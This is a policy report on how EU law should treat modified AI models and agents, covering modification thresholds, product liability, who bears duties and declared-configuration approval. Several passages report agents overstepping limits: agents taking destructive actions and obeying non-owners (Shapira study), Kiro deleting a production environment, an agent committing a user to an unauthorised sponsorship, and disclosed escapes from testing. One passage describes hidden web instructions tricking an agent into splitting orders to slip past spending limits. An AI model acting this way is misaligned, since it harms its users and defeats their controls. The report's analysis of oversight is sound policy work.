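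Designation doesn't close this gap for the purchasing agent, because its model already has systemic-risk status. It could help with a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP. If an outside firm's scaffold brought that model up to the level of the most advanced ones, the Commission could try to designate it under the criterion about the tools a model can access. The stricter duties would apply to the original developer, as the model's provider, once the Commission informed it. The firm that built the scaffold would have no new duties, and if the developer had published the weights, the developer would have little control over the product that led to the designation.

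The original developer's continuing duties help more. The developer of the purchasing agent's model has to reassess the model when it learns of a scaffold that materially changes what the model can do. But the developer might not learn of the scaffold, since the firm apparently doesn't have to tell anyone, and CERRE doubts that a company with many API customers can monitor everything those customers build. For a model without systemic risk, the developer has no duty to assess systemic risks.

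The size of the remaining gap therefore depends on the model. A leading model that runs only on its developer's servers is fairly well covered, because the developer must reassess it and can see unusual use. A slightly smaller model with published weights is hardly covered, because if someone builds a much better scaffold for it, no company has to do anything until the Commission notices and acts.

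### Comparing models by what they do

The Commission uses compute as a stand-in for a change in the model, but some researchers would prefer to measure the change directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

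Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, which is a set of scores for four broad cognitive domains. The tester compares the profiles of the original and modified models by adding up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's scores and b₁ to b₄ are the modified model's. If d exceeds a set limit, the modified model counts as new. An alternative is to use only the largest of the four differences. These invented scores show how the two can diverge:

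| Model | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Sum of differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on past orders | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Much better in one domain | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Slightly better in all four | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

With a limit of 1, the model fine-tuned on past orders still counts as the old model under both measures. The model that is much better in one domain counts as new under both. The model that is slightly better in every domain counts as new only if the tester adds up the differences.

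Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the sum because it adds up small steps. If the improvement in all four domains came in four updates, each raising one domain by 0.4, the sum would still reach 1.6. The largest difference from the original would never exceed 0.4, so a company could change the whole model without reaching the limit. But a regulator worried about one dangerous ability might prefer the largest difference, since a big jump in one domain could matter more than small gains in four. Both measures also treat losses like gains. A model that lost 1.6 points through heavy compression would be just as "new" as one that gained 1.6, although it would probably be less dangerous.

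The other method compares individual answers. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If the models were unrelated, they would both pick the right answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3% of the time, so we would expect them to agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models of the same accuracy. The modified model counts as new if the score falls below a set limit. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gave to every option.

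The two methods can give opposite results. The models in this example have the same overall accuracy and could have identical capability profiles, but they disagree on a tenth of the questions. In another case, a modified model might differ from the original only in that it can now solve the hardest questions. Most of its answers would be unchanged, but its capability profile would show a large gain.

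Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because a general-purpose model is defined by its breadth, and because comparisons of answers depend heavily on which questions the tester chooses. But a profile can miss a narrow improvement, such as skill in one kind of cyberattack. It also measures a model's abilities but not its tendencies, so removing the model's safeguards might barely change the profile. The researchers suggest adding tendencies but leave this to later work. They set no limits for either method, which they regard as mainly a matter of policy.

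Testing every modified model would be a burden, so they also consider stand-ins such as cost, compute, and the amount and variety of data. They propose testing these stand-ins by applying one technique, such as LoRA fine-tuning, to several models in varying amounts and seeing whether any of these quantities predicts the change in the profile. A limit on compute could then correspond to a known amount of change. The Commission's one-third threshold needs this kind of test. Since most modifiers use a few popular techniques, a regulator could concentrate on those.

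None of this would cover a new scaffold. Pacchiardi and colleagues class scaffolding, tool use and better prompts as techniques that leave the model unmodified, even if they improve its performance. They leave open how far a regulator should take such parts of the system into account.

### Sorting changes by their consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but also require anyone who modifies a model to carry out a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong as a result. If the scan showed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider even if it had used very little compute. Their main objection is that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour greatly and unexpectedly. They were responding to the Commission's consultation draft, but the objection applies equally to the final rule.

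They apply the combined test to the usual ways of adapting a model:

| Change | Usual result | Exception or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a document database | Insubstantial | Substantial if it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a database of nuclear secrets |
| New system prompt | Insubstantial | Substantial if it tells the model to produce hate speech, for example |
| Custom chatbot with its own instructions and memory | Insubstantial | Substantial if it poses as a doctor without safeguards |
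| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Substantial if the data is likely to make the model discriminate or cause other serious harm |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial | It can reshape how the model makes decisions |
| Removing safeguards by changing the weights | Substantial | It greatly increases risk for little compute |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Entirely new model | The smaller model may behave differently from the original |

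This handles someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards much better than a compute threshold does. It could also cover scaffolds, although Hacker and Holweg don't discuss agents with browsers and command lines. If a prompt or a memory module can be a substantial modification because of its consequences, a scaffold presumably can be too.

The test would be harder to apply than the one-third rule. Firms could disagree in good faith about what counts as a major risk, and a firm that wants to avoid a provider's duties would be judging its own product. The proposal also seems too lenient in treating a modification as insubstantial if it makes one risk worse but improves several others that matter more for the product's purpose. A change that made a purchasing agent more accurate and less biased, but also much better at hacking, might count as insubstantial because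 hacking has little to do with purchasing.

It would also be odd to treat a firm that has only written software around an existing model as the provider of a new one. A model's provider must, among other things, describe the training data, and the firm has none to describe. Hacker and Holweg see a similar problem with a maintenance assistant that consults outdated manuals and gives workers dangerous advice. Tests of the model wouldn't reveal the error, because they would compare its answers with the same outdated manuals. Hacker and Holweg conclude that liability law and the rules for high-risk systems should usually deal with such cases.

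Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, and can be liable for deaths, injuries, and damage to consumers' property or data. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 2026. Under general EU product-safety rules, a change can be substantial if the original risk assessment didn't foresee it and it increases the risk. A scaffold that made an agent more dangerous could meet that test.

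Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition of substantial modification should take priority for AI. Every new provider would then also be a new manufacturer, and companies would have only one test to apply. But this could extend the gap to liability law, because the definition in Article 3(23) presupposes a conformity assessment and most agents never have one. The approach would work only if courts also accepted Hacker and Holweg's broader reading of the term.

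### A change to what?

Both proposals offer ways to judge how much a model has changed, but neither precisely defines which parts belong to the model. Hacker and Holweg treat a new system prompt for the purchasing agent as a modification of the model, though usually an insubstantial one. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count it as a modification of the model at all. The two groups could run the same tests on the same agent and still disagree about how much the model has changed, because they are assessing different things.

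Sun and colleagues' definition would settle this disagreement because it treats the prompt and scaffold as part of the system and an adapter as part of the model. A regulator could then use capability profiles to decide whether an adapter had produced a new model, while holding the scaffold and inference budget constant.

A regulator could assess a new scaffold by holding the weights constant and comparing the agent's scores before and after the change. A large difference would be evidence that the system had changed, and the firm that built the scaffold would naturally be responsible for it. The AI Act has no such test for systems, and regulators would have no earlier scores to compare for most agents.

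## Should duties attach to the weights, the product or the company?

The EU has one set of duties for model makers and another for system makers, but a firm can greatly improve a scaffold without being subject to either. Researchers who want to close this gap disagree about who should have the main duties. Some would place them on the developer of the weights, some on the firm that sells the finished product, and some on any company that spends enough on AI. Others would give duties to several of these at once.

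Four tests help in comparing these positions. Duties should increase when an agent can do more. Whoever has a duty must be able to reduce the risk. A regulator must be able to check the result. The arrangement must also still work after someone changes the agent, which can happen at any time.

### Duties on the weights

Only a few organisations can train a leading model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that training at this scale takes so much computing power and energy that regulators can track who is doing it, and that the size of a training run roughly predicts the model's capabilities. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions the further advantage that a high compute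 threshold automatically exempts small developers.

Some risks are also easier to reduce in the model than in everything people build on it. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) makes this argument about risks that spread from a model into every product that contains it. Suppose a model can recite private medical records from its training data, and 1,000 firms have built agents on it. The developer can remove the records from the data or train the model not to repeat them. Each firm can only add a filter, and some of the 1,000 filters will work poorly.

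The case is stronger when the weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies. Before release, one organisation can still decide whether others will be able to fine-tune the model and build on it freely.

A model's developer doesn't know what others will build with it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only when a model runs in a particular scaffold, with particular tools, in a particular place. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares a huge, up-to-date model that only writes text with a smaller, older one that runs in a loop and can change a company's database. In the paper's terms, the first has no agency and the second is highly agentic.

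They are right about what the two can affect, but the model still matters. The older model may do its job badly, and a better one in the same loop could do far more good or harm. A duty on the weights can account for how skilled an agent might become, but not for what somebody has allowed it to access.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute will remain a workable way to choose which models to regulate. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, lawmakers have to decide whether all that use counts as training. If it does, the compute total mostly measures how popular the model is. A developer could also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model with that design below the threshold. The new model might be more capable than the older one, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to regulate it the same way.

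If a law ignored compute and applied to any model with a dangerous ability, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, because those that didn't look would stay outside the law. The EU mostly avoids this by using compute to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what safeguards the developer needs. A small model that performs like a large one can still be trained with too little compute to require testing.

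### Duties on the product

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's office. The agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight, including a second agent as chief executive, and the business did much better in its own offices. But the same system lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

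Gardhouse and colleagues tell this story to show how unevenly agents perform and how easily users can manipulate them. It is only an anecdote, but it counts against assessing an agent just once, in one place. The same system did well at Anthropic and later failed at the newspaper, and the obvious difference was the people making requests.

Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly to "artifact-centric" regulation, which attaches duties to a fixed technical object. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, so they can grow while its legal category stays the same. The objection applies to products as well as models if the law examines them only once. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to watch how agents behave in use, and to draw on contract law, tort law and financial regulation, which already govern many of the settings where agents act.

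The best argument for making the product's builder responsible is that the builder controls the agent's permissions. A system prompt can tell an agent not to delete files, but the agent may delete them anyway if someone tricks it or it behaves unexpectedly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore argues for enforcing limits outside the model. It cites a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents with a command line, email and lasting memory carried out destructive actions, obeyed people who didn't own them and let outsiders take partial control of a system.

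*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025. Better weights might have made that mistake less likely, but an agent without permission to delete the environment couldn't have done it, whatever its weights. The people who build and install an agent decide its permissions.

Hacker and Holweg would move oversight towards the orchestration layer, the part of a system that coordinates several agents. This layer splits up a job, chooses an agent for each piece, passes information between them and decides when to stop for human approval. In a larger version of the purchasing agent, one agent might collect quotes, a second compare them and a third place orders. Even if each agent passed its own tests, the system could still order 10,000 too many bolts because the coordinator passed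 on an old stock figure, an error that only a test of the whole system would catch.

They also discuss a possible new legal category for "base agents", which many firms would build into their own products. One of their examples is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. It isn't high-risk under the AI Act because this use isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and another company bears the duties for its model. New rules could require whoever assembles such an agent to assess its tools, the limits on its autonomy and how one mistaken step leads to others.

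Hacker and Holweg also give the counterargument that most of the risk originates in the model, which the law already covers, and that the agent only channels what the model can do. This fairly describes a thin scaffold around a leading model, but it is much less convincing for a security updater that can reach millions of machines, or for an agent built on several small models that all fall below the compute thresholds.

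### What the product's builder can't do

A firm that builds on someone else's model often has duties it can't properly carry out. If it turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, it has to meet requirements on training data it has never seen. Hacker and Holweg call compliance almost impossible because negotiators on the AI Act removed model providers from the provision that requires original providers to help new ones.

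That is slightly too pessimistic, because model providers must still give firms some information. The Digital Omnibus, adopted after Hacker and Holweg's paper, also spells out that the original provider of a *system* must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing, unless it has ruled out high-risk uses. A developer that supplies only a model doesn't owe that help.

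Most small firms couldn't do the harder tests even with full access. METR, which specialises in evaluating agents, pays technical staff such as research engineers $200,000 to $340,000 a year, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A ten-person firm selling a purchasing agent won't hire a research engineer at that salary to test whether its agent could hack into a power company.

General agents cause a further problem because they have no single purpose to test for. On Hacker and Holweg's reading of the AI Act, a doctor who uses a general chatbot for diagnosis becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The doctor is well placed to notice a bad diagnosis but cannot fix the chatbot. The Commission's draft guidelines would shift some of a provider's duties to vendors, but no vendor can test a general assistant on every job people might give it.

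### How the Product Liability Directive divides responsibility

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on liability for defective products treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

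Suppose the purchasing agent confuses two grades of steel and orders weak bolts for a machine guard. The guard comes loose and injures a worker. The worker could sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the finished product. If the fault lay in the model, the worker could also sue the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component, which can be any "tangible or intangible" item that is part of a product. Either company could have to pay the full amount and then try to recover some of it from the other.

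The developer has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the firm's product or from the firm's instructions. The firm has no such defence, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it chose to build into its product. A court might decide that the agent's mistake was too remote from the injury, because someone at the factory also fitted the bolts. But if the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the worker only has to show that the defect or link was likely.

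A consultancy that gave the agent a new scaffold and resold it could be liable as the manufacturer of a substantially modified product, unless it proved that the defect was in a part its changes hadn't affected. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

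Because the first condition covers performance, a scaffold that makes an agent far more capable could meet it even if the agent's purpose and weights stay the same. The scaffold would also have to affect the risk.

A manufacturer that makes the change itself stays liable. As long as it can send updates, the product remains within its control, and it can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale. It is less likely to be liable when a customer connects an outside tool, because making a connection possible, or failing to forbid it, doesn't count as consent. But courts also consider how a product can be expected to behave when used with other products, so a firm may still have sold a defective agent if the agent becomes dangerous when connected to an ordinary email account.

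According to Product Law Perspective (2026), agents already on sale stay under the old rules until a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. An agent that gets a new model or scaffold every few months may soon come under the new rules.

The directive's main limitation is that it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally or property they use exclusively for work. The factory therefore couldn't claim under the directive for a wrecked machine, or for its losses if the purchasing agent ordered ten times too many bolts. It would have to rely on its contract or on other liability law.

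Many of the losses that agents cause will be of this kind. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. He hadn't chosen the sponsorship, and the developer could hardly have foreseen that particular deal. Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find the point where it departed from the task the user had authorised.

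The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside any commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a defective scaffold and a firm builds it into a product, the firm is liable and the volunteer isn't. This is reasonable, since the firm makes money from the product and could have tested it. But if a criminal uses the same scaffold, victims may have no realistic way to recover damages.

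Liability helps mainly by giving companies a reason to test before they sell. It can't replace an assessment when the possible harm is greater than the company could pay for, or when nobody could trace the harm to one product.

### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the size of the developer. In their sample wording, a law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI models. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a law could count spending on computing alone, or combine spending with a model threshold. (Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.)

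They compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, which is why American law regulates many financial companies as companies. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they constantly change their models and software.

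Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behaviour. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own test, but someone inside the company could use them together. Duties on the company also suit the escapes from testing that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, because those duties would apply whether or not the model was already on the market.

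A company-based law also doesn't need to define a new model. The developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk. Switching on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 adapter would probably qualify, and nobody would have to argue about whether the model had been "substantially modified". Someone would still have to judge how much added capability counts as a lot. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but reply that such difficulties come from the subject, not from the law's definitions.

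Large companies might try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. A developer that spends $1.6 billion could set up four that spend $400 million each. Banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and so few companies are involved that a regulator would easily notice the split.

The sample wording counts spending to "develop or train" advanced models, so a company that spent $2 billion on scaffolds for other developers' models might not be covered. That would be strange in a proposal that rests partly on how much scaffolds contribute to agents' capability. A legislator could close this gap by also counting spending on agents.

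Officials in the US executive branch are actively considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. Such a body writes and enforces rules for its own industry under government supervision, and its rules have the force of law. The version Lawfare describes would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect regulatory capture or rules that stifle the industry.

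### Capable agents from small firms

Gardhouse and colleagues object that laws aimed at large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller ones. They cite the California and New York laws, but the criticism is only partly fair to those laws because both start from a model's training compute. It applies fully to a threshold based only on spending.

A firm could spend $40 million a year turning published weights into an agent that finds flaws in computer networks. That is 4% of the $1 billion threshold. The original developer paid for the expensive training, so the firm pays only for fine-tuning, tools and inference. If legislators lowered the threshold to $40 million to cover this firm, the law would also cover many harmless firms and lose much of its simplicity.

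Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose risks of their own, so a law for them is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. This is a convincing defence of regulating large companies, but it doesn't address the $40 million firm. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

### Duties on both the model and the product

The EU already places duties on both models and high-risk systems. This makes sense because only the developer can change the model's training, and the firm using the agent can take away its permission to spend money.

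Layering duties can easily duplicate work. Suppose a thorough test of hacking ability costs €200,000, and 500 firms sell agents built on the same model. If every firm runs the test, they spend €100 million, mostly on measuring the same weights. If the developer runs it once with a strong scaffold, and each firm spends €5,000 checking its own tools and permissions, the total is €2.7 million.

Firms can rely on the developer's tests only if they can see what the developer tested. A firm that adds a tool needs to know if the developer never tried it, because the developer's result may no longer hold. Firms also have to tell the developer about better scaffolds.

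Companies that supply tools may fall outside both sets of duties. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this perhaps the hardest part of the "many-hands problem", in which so many people contribute to an agent that nobody sees all the risks. The AI Act's rule on supplier contracts covers only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't require the purchasing agent's suppliers to report a change to their price servers.

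These problems are smaller when one company controls everything. Anthropic, for example, can test Claude inside Claude Code without needing anything from another company. Nugteren notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that many products already coordinate several agents under a single provider, but focuses on agents that interact across company boundaries. For products that cross those boundaries, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already have to collect, for example in the EU's AI Office.

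Pooling that information would help, but much of it describes products before their release and soon goes out of date. Two specific duties would probably help more. The law could require developers to tell the firms that build on a model which tools and inference budgets they used in testing. It could also require those firms to tell the developer when a change lets their agent do something dangerous that the developer's tests had ruled out. The second duty would be hard to enforce against a firm that doesn't test, although joint liability gives the developer a reason to ask.

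### The four tests applied

| Who has the duty | Does it follow capability? | Can they act? | Can a regulator check? | Does it survive later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, for the weights | Partly; misses gains from other people's scaffolds | Yes before release, hardly at all once the weights are public | Fairly well, since there are few leading models | Poorly, unless the developer hears about the changes |
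| Builder, for the product | Yes if the law tests the product, no if it looks only at purpose | Yes for tools and permissions, no for the model's training | Poorly, since there are so many products | Yes if changes reopen the assessment |
| Large company, for all its work | Roughly; spending identifies the leaders but not what a particular agent can do | Yes for everything it controls | Best, though it depends on what the company reveals | Yes for its own changes, no for other people's |
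| Developer and builder together | Best, if they share information | Yes, if each duty goes to whoever controls that part | Expensive | Mostly, with gaps for outside tools |

Regulators' ability to check compliance deserves more weight than it usually gets. In late 2025 the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in six units, only some of whom would enforce the rules on agents. METR had 30 people for a much narrower job. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff at the AI Office earned $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. An office like this can examine a few developers closely but can't test every agent on the market, especially if 40% of business applications contain one by the end of 2026, as Gartner predicts in a forecast cited by Hacker and Holweg.

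A regulator with limited staff should therefore focus mostly on the large developers, and require them to test their models with good scaffolds and generous budgets before release. Product builders should have narrower duties over what they control: enforcing permission limits outside the model, asking for human approval before costly or irreversible actions, and keeping logs. A regulator can check these by sampling products and reading the logs after an accident. Requiring every builder to test whether its product can help with biological weapons or hacking would be expensive and produce mostly poor tests.

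This division would cover the purchasing agent reasonably well, but it would do little about the $40 million firm, whose agent is dangerous because of what it can do, not because of careless permissions. For such a firm, the builder's duties would have to grow with the agent's capability, and the law would need a way to measure the agent as it actually runs.

It would do even less about someone who downloads weights, removes the safeguards and runs the model at home. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that controls would work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in making hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by giving defenders the most capable models.

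## Could a law assess declared configurations instead?

A law could also assess an agent as it runs, by approving a range of configurations in advance. The firm that sells the agent would declare which model versions, scaffolds, tools, permissions and inference budgets the agent may use, and a tester would check that range. The firm could then change anything within the range without asking, but a change outside it would reopen the assessment. This rule would cover improvements that a training-compute threshold misses, such as a better scaffold. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars already use similar rules.

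### How the rule would work

1. The provider writes the declaration. For each part of the agent it gives a list or an upper limit, and it states what the agent is for and what results it must achieve.
2. A regulator or licensed auditor picks configurations from anywhere in the range and tests them. The provider shouldn't pick them, because it could offer a poor scaffold to get a low capability score.
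3. The provider builds the limits into the product and keeps logs that show which configuration handled each task.
4. If the provider makes a change within the range, it records the change and runs any test that the declaration calls for.
5. If it wants to make a change outside the range, it waits until the tester has assessed the new range.

The firm behind the purchasing agent might file a declaration like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

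| Part | Declared range |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Buying supplies for factories |
| Model version | The developer's June or September release, with or without an adapter trained on past orders |
| Scaffold | One agent, at most 200 steps per task, with a memory limited to notes on suppliers and past orders |
| Tools | Stock database, price queries and emails to approved suppliers, order form; no web browser or command line |
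| Permissions | Orders up to €5,000 without a human signature and up to €50,000 with one |
| Inference budget | Up to 2 million tokens per task |
| Required results | At least 98% of test orders correct, and none above the limits |

The declaration contains no test of hacking ability, on the assumption that the model's developer has already tested the model with more tools and a larger budget than this agent has. Over the next year, the firm and its customers want to make five changes:

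| Change | Inside or outside the range? |
|---|---|
| A factory lowers its limit for unsigned orders from €5,000 to €1,000 | Inside, because the declaration sets only a maximum |
| The firm raises the token limit from 1 million to 2 million for difficult suppliers | Inside |
| The firm retrains the adapter on this year's orders | Inside, if the new version passes the declared tests |
| The firm gives the agent a web browser | Outside |
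| The firm switches to the developer's new December release | Outside |

Under the EU's current rules, none of these changes would give the firm new duties.

Adding the browser wouldn't necessarily mean repeating the whole assessment. CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that a change doesn't affect. With an agent, it is harder to tell which aspects are unaffected. A web page could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into splitting one large order into several small ones, so a browser could undermine the €5,000 limit even if the two seem unrelated.

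As the December release shows, a firm that rents access to a model can keep to its declaration only if the developer offers fixed versions and gives notice before withdrawing them. If the developer withdrew the September release at a month's notice, the firm would have a month to get the replacement assessed. It could avoid the rush by declaring a procedure that lets any later release from the same developer replace the current one if it passes the same tests.

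### Similar rules for devices, cars and aircraft

| Rule | Who declares | Who checks | What reopens approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change control plans for AI medical devices (US) | The manufacturer | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or a planned one that the manufacturer doesn't test as promised |
| UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software | The vehicle's manufacturer | An approval authority | An update that affects the approval; the certificate for the manufacturer's update process also expires after three years at most |
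| Supplemental type certificates for aircraft (US) | Whoever designs the alteration | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Another major change to the design |
| Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system | The provider itself for most uses on the Act's list, an outside body for many products | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose |

The FDA's rule comes closest to a declared configuration. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a manufacturer can change an approved device without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan that the agency has approved. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts: a description of each planned change, a protocol for testing it with pass marks fixed in advance, and a risk assessment.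 The risk assessment must cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes.

One of the guidance's hypothetical devices analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan lets the manufacturer extend the device to other phones and tablets, as long as the camera meets a minimum specification and the software performs as well as the plan requires. The manufacturer can therefore add two new phones without a new application. It does need a new application to use a heat-sensing camera, because the plan doesn't mention one, or to offer a version for patients, because the approved device is for healthcare providers. The camera specification works like the purchasing agent's token limit, since the manufacturer doesn't have to name every phone in advance.

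The FDA's rule is more lenient than the five steps above in one respect. For most devices, a change outside the plan needs a new application only if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. A rule for agents should probably copy this, because otherwise a firm might need approval to correct a spelling mistake in its scaffold. But if a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can go to court or have it seized.

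Carmakers face two kinds of check under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). First, the manufacturer must show an approval authority that it manages software updates properly. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, according to a presentation by the engineering firm Intecs Solutions (2021). Second, each approved system has an identification number for its software configuration. The manufacturer must be able to show which software versions the number covers, and must assess whether each update affects the approval, as the software company itemis explains. If an update does, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval, according to Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis.

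This arrangement assesses the company and the configuration together. The manufacturer still judges its own updates, much as a developer under California's SB 53 largely decides which changes need a new report. But an authority has at least examined how the manufacturer makes that judgement. If an agent's logs included a similar identification number, an investigator could see which configuration placed a bad order.

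The aircraft rule is the most useful model for changes made by outsiders. Under Part 21 of the US federal aviation regulations, a company that designs a major alteration to someone else's aircraft, such as a different engine, applies to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate and must show that the altered aircraft still meets the airworthiness requirements. If the change is so extensive that the FAA has to examine practically the whole aircraft again, the company needs a new type certificate. The supplier of a ready-made scaffold could similarly seek approval for its use with named model versions.

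Supplemental certificates commonly require the installer to check that the alteration is compatible with any others already on the aircraft. This means the FAA doesn't have to test every combination, but it has to rely on the installer's competence. Few firms that connect tools to an agent have anyone with comparable training, and they have no agreed list of things to check.

Article 43(4) applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The general definition in Article 3(23) goes further, because it excludes planned changes whether or not the system learns. The provider of a high-risk recruiting agent could therefore plan for two scaffolds and three budgets from the start. If the provider later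 built an unplanned third scaffold, the agent would probably need a new assessment, since Recital 128 gives a change of "software architecture" as an example.

The EU's version is weaker than the FDA's because many providers would approve their own plans. The FDA reviews every planned change before authorising the device, while a provider that assesses its own recruiting agent could write a very broad plan and wait to see whether an authority objects. Nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will interpret these plans, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

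### Testing 180 combinations

Suppose a provider declares three model versions, five scaffolds, four tool sets and three budgets. That makes 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 180 combinations, and each additional model version adds 60.

The computing can be inexpensive if attempts are short. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 testing nine combinations of model and scaffold, each of which attempted 100 coding tasks twice, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. At that rate, 180 combinations would cost about $4,300. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so testing the 180 combinations at that limit would cost about $360,000. Testers would also have to search the 36,000 logs for attempts that ended early because of a fault in the scaffold.

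A tester could start from one combination and vary one setting at a time, which takes 12 tests (1 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 2). This works well if switching scaffolds has about the same effect on every model, but it can fail badly, as the office tasks that Li and colleagues used show. GLM-5.2 scored 0.887 in Codex and 0.855 in Claude Code, a drop of 0.032. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.698 in Codex, so a tester who expected the same drop would predict 0.666 in Claude Code, but it scored 0.923.

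Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They compared pairs of models across pairs of scaffolds, and in six of nine cases the model that scored higher on one scaffold scored lower on the other. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because one of the leads was only half a percentage point.

Twenty well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings at least once. They would have included Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but perhaps only with the smallest budget, which could have hidden most of what it can do.

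### Testing the strongest configuration

The most practical reply is to test the strongest configurations that the declaration allows. If more tokens and more tools never make an agent less capable, the tester can set both to the maximum and test only the 15 combinations of model and scaffold. If none of them reaches a danger threshold, the other 165 configurations shouldn't either.

That assumption is reasonable for budgets but less so for tools. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which a company cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Repeating the 15 tests with a small tool set would bring the total to 30 tests, which is still manageable.

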